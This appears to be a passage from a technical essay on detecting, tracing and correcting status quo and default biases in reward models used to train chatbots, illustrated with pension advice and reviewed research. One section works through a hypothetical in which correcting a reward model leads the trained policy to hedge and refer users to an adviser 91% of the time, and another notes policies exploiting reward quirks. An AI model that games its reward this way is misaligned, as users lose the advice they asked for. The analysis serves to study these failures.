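Model P is invented, but there are reasons to expect something like it. Nebel, citing the psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall, notes that people tend to regard existing things as good and long-standing things as better. *Longer is Better?*, from the University of Arkansas, describes people making this assumption about products, politicians, companies and cultures, and suggests that it may even lend legitimacy to practices such as torture. Blanchar (2016) proposes a link to mere exposure, since the most familiar arrangement is often the existing one.

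In two studies, *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* found that people who resist change rated long-standing or common things more favourably, whereas people who accept change rated them less favourably. So the familiarity term could be positive or negative, depending on whom a company hires as raters.

For preference data specifically, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters have a "typicality bias", a preference for conventional text. They measure how typical a response is by the probability that a base model gives it, and write the reward as:

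reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability under the base model) + noise

A positive α means that, of two equally useful responses, the more predictable one gets the higher reward. To estimate it, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response for correctness and for overall helpfulness. The researchers found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical response got the higher helpfulness rating. It often did:

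| Base model used to measure typicality | α (± standard error) | Increase in odds per standard deviation | Rise in chance of winning, from 1 SD less typical to 1 SD more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 ± 0.07 | 42% | 17 points |
| GLM 4.5 | 0.65 ± 0.07 | 47% | 19 points |

A 42% increase in the odds raises the margin by log(1.42), or 0.35, about three times the hypothetical 0.12 lean toward "stay". Using all 28,283 pairs and controlling for correctness gave slightly lower values of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

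The association is solid, but the evidence doesn't show that all of it is bias. The paired responses are matched only on correctness, so one can still be clearer, more complete or closer to what the user wanted. Base models may well assign higher probability to clear writing than to muddled writing. If so, α partly reflects merit, and this attempt to measure familiarity has the same problem as the label swap.

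This weakness is greater in a second test in the paper, which did not match responses for quality. Across four datasets, one of them labeled by GPT-4 instead of people, five base models gave the higher probability to the preferred response in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. Typical wording also does not necessarily mean a familiar arrangement. The base model would give very different probabilities to "Choose the guaranteed plan" and a rambling paragraph that recommends the same pension.

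If α is a real bias, optimisation makes it worse. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/λ) × e^(true usefulness / λ)

With α at 0.57 and λ at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, so two equally useful one-word answers that start at 60% and 40% would end at about 94% and 6%. The estimate of α uses the average log-probability per token, so it can't be used directly in the formula for longer answers. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because even a perfect estimate of raters' preferences can preserve their taste for the typical, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out. But the same paper found that some models produce text that is more varied than the human text they are meant to match, so a loss of variety isn't inevitable.

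### Options that nobody wrote down

Every swap compares options that the auditor thought of. Suppose the guaranteed plan and the index fund are equally familiar. A third plan, a collective fund whose members share investment risk, is better than either by 0.6, but the reward model subtracts 1.2 because it is unfamiliar and so scores it 0.6 below both. An audit that compared only the first two plans would find no default or familiarity effect, however many pairs it used.

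Training makes the omission hard to notice. If the policy rarely suggests a collective fund, raters rarely see one, and best-of-N can't select a response that wasn't sampled. An auditor who uses a language model to write the test items is likely to get the same few conventional options.

*Verbalized Sampling* describes a method that could help. The user asks a model for several answers, each with a probability, and can request only unlikely ones. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did. An auditor could use the method to collect unusual pension arrangements, ask specialists to add more, and compare the specialists' ranking with the reward model's. That would make the blind spot smaller, but there is no complete list of options to check against.

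### Would a less biased reward model give better advice?

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, doubt that developers should try to remove all cognitive biases. Some biases are useful shortcuts in some circumstances, and an unbiased answer isn't necessarily neutral. They imagine a self-driving car heading for three pedestrians, which could turn and hit one person instead. A car with a bias toward inaction would keep going. Neither choice is neutral, so anyone who "corrects" the car has to decide which outcome is better.

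This argument is persuasive for the car, where people disagree about the moral rule. It is weaker for a pension assigned by coin toss, where the developer has to assume only that an uninformative label shouldn't change the advice.

But removing a real bias can still make advice worse if another bias was offsetting it. Suppose a third reward model has both Q's bonus of 1.0 and P's familiarity gap of 1.3. Its margins for plan A are 1.8 when the user has A and −0.2 when the user has B, so it recommends that everyone stay, which is good advice for people in the index fund. Without the bonus, the reward model is identical to P. The measured default effect falls to zero, but both margins become 0.8, so it recommends plan A to everyone. If half the users have each plan, the share who get the better recommendation falls from 50% to zero.

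### How far each result goes

| Audit | What a positive result supports | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Label swap with ordinary prompts | The score depends on which option is current, perhaps for good reasons | A pull toward familiar options, and options outside the test |
| Label swap after a coin toss, with free and reversible switching | A label-driven bias, if the reward model took in those facts | The same two gaps, and possible overreaction to defaults that do carry information |
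| Gain–loss reversal | The score depends on the wording or on what the wording implies | A bias that affects both wordings equally |
| Reversal test with a fixed present value | The present value scores best, and someone should give a reason | A constant lean toward change, or a label effect too small to move the peak |
| Reversal test with a moving present value | A label-driven anchor, if the peak follows the label | A content-driven anchor, if the peak stays at a familiar value |
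| Count of raters' past choices | Raters chose "keep" more often, perhaps because it was better advice | A bias that better reasons for switching cancelled out |
| Swap study with new raters | Raters respond to the label, perhaps for good reasons | A shared liking for the familiar |

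## Can an audit show where an anchor came from?

If a chatbot tends to recommend whichever pension plan the user already has, it may have picked up that tendency at any of four stages. It may have learned the tendency in pretraining, from ordinary text in which people defend existing arrangements. Instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model on example requests and good answers, may have added it, perhaps because the example answers about money were cautious. Raters' choices may have trained the reward model to favor existing plans. And when the developer trains the policy, a penalty for straying from a reference model can preserve the tendency even if the reward model doesn't have it.

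### How the penalty preserves an anchor

The reference model is usually the policy as it was before training with the reward model began. For each prompt, training tries to maximise:

average reward − λ × distance from the reference model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages log(policy's probability / reference model's probability) over the policy's responses. If the reference model recommends staying 50% of the time and the policy does so 80% of the time, the distance is 0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.19. Without the penalty, the policy could learn to write strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

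The best trade-off between reward and distance is the ideal policy described earlier. For two responses, taking logarithms of its formula gives:

policy's log-odds of A over B = reference model's log-odds + margin / λ

Applying this to both versions of a default swap and taking half the difference gives:

policy's default effect = reference model's default effect + reward model's default effect / λ

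Here are three invented cases:

| Reference model's default effect | Reward model's default effect | Policy's default effect, λ = 0.1 | Policy's default effect, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.22 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

An auditor who runs the swap only on a finished policy with λ = 0.1 gets 1.7 in every case, even though none of the anchor comes from the reward model in one case and all of it does in another. The developer can distinguish the cases by testing the reference model and the reward model directly. Retraining the policy with a different penalty also distinguishes them, as the last column shows, but only roughly, because real training doesn't quite reach the ideal policy.

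A swap on a finished reward model has the same limitation. An effect of 0.12 might come from the raters, the base model or both, and the swap measures only the total. The base model can also affect the policy by two routes. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* points out that pretraining can bias both the reward model and the model used in the penalty.

### "Love" and "Freedom"

That paper has the most direct evidence that reward models keep something from their base models. The researchers retested the ten open reward models that Christian and colleagues had asked about the best and worst things ever. Four are built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. This time the researchers used 54 versions of the questions, and they compared two groups of values using word lists from psychology. "Agency" covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom",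 and "communion" covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family".

On the question about the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On the question about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium. The Gemma models' ten highest-scoring words included an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' top ten included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

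These ten reward models also differed in their training data, so the comparison doesn't prove that the base models were responsible. The researchers therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference data and settings. When they used 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints (copies of the model saved every 1,000 training steps), then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. The labels can't have caused the remaining gap, because they were the same for both models.

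The amount of data mattered more than its source. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 to largely overcome the difference between Llama and Gemma. But reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma ones, and their gap with Llama didn't narrow during training or close even with the most data. A pair of reward models from another team also still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its values too.

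The researchers also looked for the difference in the language models themselves. Both the instruction-tuned versions, from which they had built their reward models, and the earlier pretrained versions showed it in the probabilities they gave to the words. Rearranging the formula for the ideal policy gives another test:

implied reward = λ × log(new probability / old probability) + a constant

Any two language models imply a reward that would turn one into the other. The researchers weighted this reward by each word's average probability in the two models, so that words neither would use didn't dominate. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

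These findings all concern value words in one-word answers. The study didn't measure status quo bias, and a reward model could inherit a tendency to score the word "freedom" highly without inheriting any preference about pensions.

Comparing base models also reveals only their differences. If Llama and Gemma had both learned the same preference for the status quo from similar web text, the gap between their reward models would be zero. A default swap doesn't have this weakness, because an effect of zero means that the default label makes no difference to the reward model being tested.

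### Does tuning create a bias or bring it out?

The evidence suggests that omission bias comes from tuning, since Cheung and colleagues found it in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but not in the base model. Dolan reports the same pattern for the bias towards saying "no", and says both biases were also missing from Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, concluded that the biases came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour.

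The comparison treats all of the chatbot's tuning as one step, so it can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of raters' preferences. The pretrained model may also have shown no bias only because it barely understood the question format and answered almost at random. Centaur makes this explanation less likely, since it was trained to answer such questions.

A model can also score low for bias in one answer format and high in another. When Huang tested GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning, it showed almost no bias between "yes" and "no" (−0.08 out of a possible 1). With answers labelled "A" and "B", it leaned strongly toward endorsing whatever the question proposed (0.42). A comparison of pretrained and tuned models should therefore vary the answer format.

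An older study, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), also attributes bias to tuning. It tested three biases, including the certainty effect, a preference for a sure gain over a gamble that is worth more on average. The score for this effect is the change in how often a model picks an option when that option becomes certain. It was 0.00 for the original GPT-3, 0.24 for an instruction-tuned successor and 0.67 for one also trained on human feedback. Mistral 7B's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 with instruction tuning. Results for another bias, the pull of an inferior decoy option, were mixed.

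Two years later, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, separately on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, and tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases.

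Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a measure of grouping that runs from −1 to 1, the models scored 0.104 when sorted by pretraining, 0.028 when sorted by instruction data, and 0.014 when sorted at random. The difference was statistically significant, but even the pretraining groups were loose. Six models that other developers had tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

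The average over 32 biases conceals very different results for the two that matter most here. These are the scores from the three runs of each combination, on the scale that Malberg and colleagues use:

| Pretrained model | Instruction data | Status quo bias | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | −0.53, −0.44, 0.27 | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.02, 0.03, −0.02 | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 |
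| T5 | Flan | −0.01, 0.05, 0.52 | −0.06, 0.09, 0.29 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.04, −0.04, −0.06 | 0.14, 0.22, 0.04 |

The framing effect tracks the pretrained model, averaging about 0.5 for OLMo and 0.1 for T5, whichever instruction data they were trained on. Status quo bias doesn't track the pretrained model or the instruction data. When OLMo was trained on Tulu-2, changing only the random seed moved the bias from −0.53 to 0.27, a bigger change than swapping the pretrained model or the instruction data made on average.

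Even the framing result is uncertain. To save computing time, the researchers used a lighter form of tuning and a small sample of Flan. The original, fully tuned models had framing scores of 0.35 for OLMo and 0.44 for T5, so the large gap in OLMo's favour disappears. The original T5 model also had a status quo score of 0.86, far above any of its three replicas. The experiment supports the idea that pretraining has a general influence, but it doesn't show where status quo bias comes from.

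The two conclusions can both be right. In the 2025 paper, Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates a latent bias and that tuning affects how strongly the model expresses it. A pretrained model could then seem unbiased but show a bias after tuning, even though the same tuning wouldn't produce that bias in a different model. Cheung and colleagues' results fit this idea only in part. All four chatbots they tested leaned toward inaction, although they came from three companies, so either their pretraining created the same latent bias or the companies' tuning had similar effects.

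Where a bias comes from may also depend on its type. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed social stereotypes through more than 780 checkpoints in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. In a small OLMo 2 model, stereotyping rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining, and later tuning changed it little. The models tended to prefer stereotypes whose words often appeared together in their pretraining text. A model can learn that kind of association by predicting the next word, and it may learn to associate "greatest" with "freedom" in the same way. A default effect depends on how the advice relates to the user's situation, so it may appear later and depend more on tuning.

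### Copying a bias that the text calls a mistake

Pretraining text includes a great deal of research on human biases. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) give a reason to think this research could do harm, even though it describes the biases as errors. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B about an invented experiment on coin-toss bets, then offered the models the same bets. From the answers, they calculated how heavily each model weighed losses relative to gains, with 1 meaning equal weight.

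Qwen's ratio was about 0.94 when the people in the experiment had sought gains and 1.74 when they had avoided losses. GPT-4o's ratio rose less, from about 1.07 to between 1.22 and 1.26. Whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583 made almost no difference.

The researchers then gave the models abstracts of real papers on loss aversion. GPT-4o's own ratio was 1.79 after an abstract that reported a human ratio of 1.96, and 1.04 after one that reported 1.07. The prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which makes this result less surprising. The invented experiment came with no such instruction, so it is better evidence of spontaneous copying.

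Similar copying during pretraining could cause models to learn status quo bias from papers about it. But these experiments put the text in the prompt of an already trained model and didn't vary the training data, so they suggest a possible mechanism but don't show where the bias came from.

### Labels contain more than raters' opinions

Tracing an anchor to the preference data doesn't prove that raters had the bias. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model on 25 subsets of each of two public datasets. Each comparison appeared in 20 of the 25 subsets, so the researchers could measure how much more probability the reward models gave to the preferred response when they had trained on that comparison.

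In PRISM, a dataset of responses from 21 chatbots, the reward models relied heavily on which chatbot wrote each response. In the other dataset, Community, they did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference in those people's English or the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. These associations have not been shown to be causal.

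Raters' preference for one chatbot's style could create a content-driven anchor. It couldn't create a default effect, because it would raise the scores of that chatbot's responses equally under both versions of the prompt. If that chatbot usually recommends guaranteed pensions, the reward model may learn to favour them, and an auditor might wrongly attribute this to raters' preference for familiar options. Training the reward model with and without that chatbot's responses would test whether the style preference is the cause.

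### Tracing a default effect

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have traced a default effect through training. Lee and colleagues say they didn't examine how omission bias changes during instruction tuning or RLHF, and leave this to future work. An experiment to trace a default effect would give the same swapped items to every possible source: the raters, the pretrained model, its instruction-tuned version, the reward model at regular checkpoints and the finished policy.

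The default effects of the raters and the reward model are directly comparable. For the language models, the margin is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses, and the penalty formula connects the two scales. A reward model's final layer, which outputs the score, usually starts out random, so the first useful checkpoint comes after some training.

Measuring each stage shows when the effect appears, but the researchers also have to vary the possible causes. They would train reward models on two base models, F and G, and on two versions of the labels. One version uses raters' real choices on swapped training pairs, which have a default effect of, say, 0.24. The other is balanced, so that the same plan wins whichever one is current. Everything else in the preference data stays the same. The reward models' default effects might be:

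| | Balanced labels | Raters' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Base model F | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Base model G | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Raters' labels add 0.20 with either base model, and using F instead of G adds 0.10. With balanced labels, G still has an effect of 0.30. This could come from a bias that both base models share, in which case comparing only the two models would understate the influence of pretraining. It could also come from the rest of the preference data, which may reward agreeing with users who seem attached to their plan. If G has the effect before any preference training, a shared bias is more likely. Retraining without the comparisons that reward agreement would test the other explanation.

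Each combination needs several runs. The status quo scores for OLMo and Tulu-2 had a standard deviation of 0.44, so the standard error would be 0.25 for an average of three runs and still 0.14 for ten. Reward models may vary less, but nobody has measured how much their default effects vary between runs.

| Pattern of results | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| The pretrained model has the effect, and so do the early reward model checkpoints, whichever labels they train on | Pretraining |
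| The pretrained model lacks the effect and the instruction-tuned version has it, as do reward models built on that version but not those built on the pretrained one | Instruction tuning |
| Raters have the effect, the reward model gains it during training, and balanced labels prevent this | Raters' labels |
| Raters and base models lack the effect, but the reward model gains it anyway | Another lesson from the preference data, such as agreeing with the user |
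| The reward model lacks the effect, but the reference model and the policy have it | The penalty |
| Raters' labels produce the effect with one base model but not the other | A combination of the labels and the base model |
| The effect changes sign between runs that differ only in their random seed | Chance in training |

Several of these patterns could occur together, in which case the sizes of the effects would show how much each source contributes.

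If pretraining is the source, finding the responsible text will be harder. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on 25 mixtures of text. Removing Reddit from one mixture brought gender stereotypes closer to neutral on two tests, but it moved racial stereotypes in opposite directions on the same tests.

Part of the tracing experiment needs no new training because the checkpoints from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* are public. An auditor could score swapped pension questions on them to see whether a default effect exists after the first 1,000 steps and whether it then grows or shrinks.

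## Does correcting a detected effect remove it?

A developer who finds a default effect can correct the reward model's scores, its training data, or how much each rater's choice counts in training. A second audit will then probably show a smaller effect, but it won't show whether a policy trained on the corrected scores gives better advice.

### Subtracting the bonus

In the earlier pension example, the guaranteed plan led by 1.4 when it was the current plan and trailed by 0.6 when the index fund was current, so the default effect was 1.0. The simplest correction subtracts 1.0 from the score of whichever response recommends the current plan. The guaranteed plan then leads by 0.4 in both cases, and repeating the label swap shows no default effect.

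Under the neutral prompt, though, the guaranteed plan led by 0.9. The label "current" added 0.5 to the guaranteed plan's score and 1.5 to the index fund's, so subtracting 1.0 from each takes too much from the guaranteed plan and too little from the index fund. After this correction, advice for people with either plan leans 0.5 further toward the index fund than advice for someone with no plan. The label swap can't detect this, because the lean is the same whichever plan is labeled "current".

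### Training on counterfactual pairs

A developer who changes the training data doesn't have to pick one number to subtract. They can add counterfactual pairs, as in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, using both versions of each prompt.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use counterfactuals to decide how much each existing pair should count. Simple rules rewrite the chosen response to neutralise its formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases, while the prompt and the rejected response stay the same. The current reward model then scores the rewrites:

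sensitivity = average change in the margin + μ × share of rewrites that score below the rejected response

weight = 1 − sensitivity, with a minimum of 0.1

Suppose the chosen response leads the rejected one by 0.8, and two rewrites of it have margins of 0.6 and −0.2. The margin changes by 0.6 on average, and half of the rewrites fall behind the rejected response. If μ is 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.7, so the pair gets 0.3 of the normal weight.

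Liu and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with and without this weighting. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, a benchmark, where superficial cues are a poor guide to quality, the weighting raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4B model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8B model. Accuracy on easy pairs barely changed.

The method has to update the weights as the model trains. With the smaller model, overall accuracy was 69.0% under ordinary training and 73.1% when the method recalculated sensitivity throughout. When it calculated sensitivity only once, before training, accuracy was 66.4%, lower than under ordinary training. Liu and colleagues explain that an untrained reward model hasn't yet learned the shortcuts, so its scores identify the wrong pairs.

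Adapting this to a default effect would require swapping the label in the prompt instead of rewriting the response, and the formula would then work less well than it seems to. For two equally good plans, swapping the label moves the margin by the same amount whether the rater chose "keep" or "switch", so the first term reduces the weight of both choices equally. If raters chose "keep" 53% of the time, the weighted share is still 53%, and the reward model still learns a margin of 0.12. Only the second term would help, because it penalises a choice of "keep" that the swap overturns. When one plan is clearly better, the swap overturns nothing, and the second term no longer separates "keep" from "switch".

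Liu and colleagues tested their reward models only on fixed benchmarks and didn't train a policy on them.

### Trusting some choices less

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, change how much a choice reveals about the reward. Many versions of the Bradley-Terry formula multiply the margin by a "rationality" number, β. With β at 1, the formula is unchanged. With β near 0, raters choose almost at random, so a choice reveals little. Developers normally use one β for all the data. Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own:

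β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice, θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls as D passes θ. For example, when k is 10 and θ is 0.5, β is 0.95 for a choice with a D of 0.2 and 0.05 for a choice with a D of 0.8.

They tested this on the management scenarios of Malberg and colleagues, covering 29 biases. Each item offered a biased answer and an unbiased one, and the researchers wrote labels that usually favored the biased answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train a policy starting from Mistral 7B, which chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before training.

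| Labels favouring the biased answer | Unbiased answers, β fixed at 1 | Unbiased answers, β varying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The algebra explains why the difference is so large. If three labels in four favour the biased answer, ordinary training gives the unbiased answer a margin of log(1/3), or −1.1. Another fixed β only rescales that margin, and the other fixed values that the researchers tried did no better. But if the biased choices get a β of 0.05 and the others get 0.95, the margin settles at about +2.5, so the language model's judgement overrides the majority of the raters' labels.

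The method therefore depends on how well the judging model recognises each bias. For the 21 biases that the model recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the share rose by at most one point. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but they defend doing so for biases that psychologists have documented over many years.

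A default effect is hard for such a judge to identify because the judge is given one comparison, and a single choice of "keep" doesn't show whether the label caused it. Suppose the judge gave every "keep" a D of 0.8 and every "switch" a D of 0.2. With the β values above, raters who chose "keep" 53% of the time would produce a margin of about 3.6 in favour of switching, thirty times the size of the original lean toward keeping. A developer could guard against this by checking the judge's estimates against a swap study.

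### Why a second audit can't settle it

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is not specific to one correction method. An audit scores a fixed set of responses, but a policy trained on the corrected reward writes new ones, and a correction that works on the audited responses may fail on these.

The reward can be modeled as a weighted sum of features, such as length and expressed confidence, plus a remainder. The standard correction estimates one feature's weight from the audit responses and subtracts that feature's contribution from the reward. Re-estimating the weights on the same responses then gives exactly zero for that feature and leaves the others unchanged, so the corrected reward model is certain to pass.

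The important result of a correction is how the policy changes. Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcomes by whether true quality rises and whether the policy's use of some other spurious feature shifts. A spurious feature adds no information about quality once the other features are known.

| True quality of the policy's responses | No other spurious feature shifts | Another spurious feature shifts |
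|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Whether a correction works can also depend on which audit responses the developer used to estimate the weight. For example, a length correction might work when fitted to human choices but fail when fitted to a language model's choices.

Their main theorem is that no score calculated on the audit responses, including accuracy, win rates and any combination of them, can distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This is true even if the auditor knows the true quality of every audit response.

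The proof constructs four situations that look identical in the audit but have different outcomes. Each response has three features, which can stand for length, confidence and usefulness. True quality is usefulness alone. The reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length. The four situations share the same audit responses, reward model and correction, and differ only in the reference model from which the policy starts.

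In some reference models, longer responses also tend to be more confident or more useful. A policy that stops pursuing length then loses some of whatever came with it. With the features measured in standard deviations and the penalty λ at 1, each average changes by minus its correlation with length:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with usefulness | Change in confidence | Change in usefulness | Outcome |
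|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Since the audit data are identical in all four rows, so is every score calculated from them.

"Substitution" is an odd word for the third row, where confidence falls, though the definition counts a shift in either direction. If the correlation were −0.5 instead of 0.5, confidence would rise and the proof would still work.

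Lamparth and colleagues point out a gap in the theorem. If the audit responses come from the reference model and the developer knows λ, the formula for the ideal policy gives how much more often the trained policy would produce each one. The developer can then reweight the audit responses to predict the outcome. The prediction becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the reference model rarely produces.

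According to a companion theorem, measuring true quality and the other spurious features in the policy's responses before and after the correction is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The hard part is measuring true quality and listing the right features.

### A shorter answer, and a worse one

To see substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on the scores of a public Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 response tokens and ran each setting four times.

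| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence stated in those answers | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

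The penalty shortened responses as intended, and a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have seen no problem. But with the larger penalty, the policy got many more trivia questions wrong, while its stated confidence in its answers rose slightly. This damage did not occur in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused it.

The proposed explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and earlier research found that reward models favour confident wording. The figures support this only in part. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers didn't test directly whether the reward model rewarded confidence in the new responses, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the correction did harm. The trivia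 result is also imprecise (95% interval 29% to 52%) and comes from one policy and one reward model.

They also retested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models, using best-of-N selection from 64 responses. One subtracts a fitted curve of reward against length. Across all prompts together, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reward model's selections fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The other correction, which removes a length signal from the reward model's internal activations, improved the selected responses for four of the five reward models and worsened them for the fifth.

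### Thirty corrections without the evidence

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the retests just described. Another twelve reported better policy responses but didn't check a stated list of other spurious features for shifts. The remaining thirteen didn't measure how the policy's true quality changed.

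So none of the 30 had enough evidence to show a clean success. Many may still have succeeded, since the review found missing measurements, not 25 failures. Liu and colleagues' results have the same gap because they trained no policy. Horter and colleagues trained one and found no significant loss on a general truthfulness test, but neither that test nor their accuracy score measures hedging or needless changes.

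### What a default effect could turn into

No published study appears to have corrected a default effect in a reward model and then trained a policy on it, so what follows is hypothetical. A user has one of two equally good pension plans. The reward model gives a bonus of 1.0 to keeping the current plan, and an undeserved 0.3 to a noncommittal reply. The reference model is equally likely to write any of three responses, and λ is 0.1:

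| Response | True quality | Reward before | Share before | Reward after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep your plan" | 0 | 1.0 | 99.9% | 0 | 4.5% |
| "Switch plans" | 0 | 0 | under 0.1% | 0 | 4.5% |
| "It depends, so ask an adviser" | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1% | 0.3 | 91% |

Removing the bonus does not change the reward for hedging, but hedging now scores highest. Repeating the label swap, which compares only the first two responses, gives a default effect of zero. But the policy has almost stopped giving advice, and its average quality has fallen from about 0 to −0.45.

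The same correction could also cause needless changes. If the bonus is 1.0 for pensions but only 0.2 for mortgages, subtracting 1.0 everywhere puts a user's current mortgage 0.8 below an equally good alternative. A policy choosing between them would then recommend switching more than 99.9% of the time.

### Telling a model to think harder

There is some evidence that a correction can reverse a bias, but it comes from prompting chatbots, not from correcting reward models. Lee and colleagues tried four prompts on the eight models in the main OMIT test. In that test, answering "no" to both versions of a dilemma counts as omission bias, and answering "yes" to both counts as action bias.

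| Before its final answer, the model had to | Average omission bias |
|---|---|
| Reason step by step | Fell |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | Fell |
| Answer, argue against that answer, then answer again | Rose |
| Imagine the same dilemma with the default reversed | Rose |

The two prompts that lowered omission bias also made consistent answers more common, so part of the improvement was real, but they also raised action bias. Suppose a model answers "no" both times in 30 of 100 pairs and "yes" both times in 5, and a prompt changes these counts to 15 and 18. Omission bias has halved, but the number of inconsistent pairs has fallen only from 35 to 33.

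The failure of the last prompt is surprising, because people are often told to imagine the reverse situation to counter status quo bias. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model unsure of a hard dilemma leans toward inaction early, and that further reasoning then justifies that choice. This explanation fits the prompt that asks for a tentative answer better than the reversed-default prompt, which doesn't ask for an early answer. The models also had to imagine the reversed dilemma without seeing it.

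### After the correction

The developer should train one policy on the original reward model and another on the corrected one, or at least run best-of-N with each, and compare the responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two reference models from different families, since their proof shows that the reference model alone can determine the outcome. Whoever judges the responses shouldn't use the reward model's criteria, because they would then repeat its mistakes.

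Tests for a default effect should include questions where the current option is better and questions where the alternative is better. The developer can then count how many users the policy wrongly tells to stay and how many it wrongly tells to switch. There should be no default effect in prompts where a coin toss assigned the current plan, but some effect should remain where experts chose it, because their choice is useful information that a correction should not discard.

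Lamparth and colleagues suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the policy's responses. Here the developer should also track hedging, referrals to an adviser, and how often the policy suggests a change nobody asked about. Even with a long list, the developer can rule out substitution only among the features tracked.

An audit should also check the spread of the reward model's scores. Halving every score leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as doubling λ, so a correction that shrinks the scores can appear to remove a bias when it has only weakened the training.

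If the advice gets worse after the developer subtracts the full measured effect, they can try subtracting a quarter, half or three quarters of it. If one of these smaller corrections improves the advice, the full correction was too large. If they all make it worse, the reward model's preference for the current option probably reflected information that users needed.
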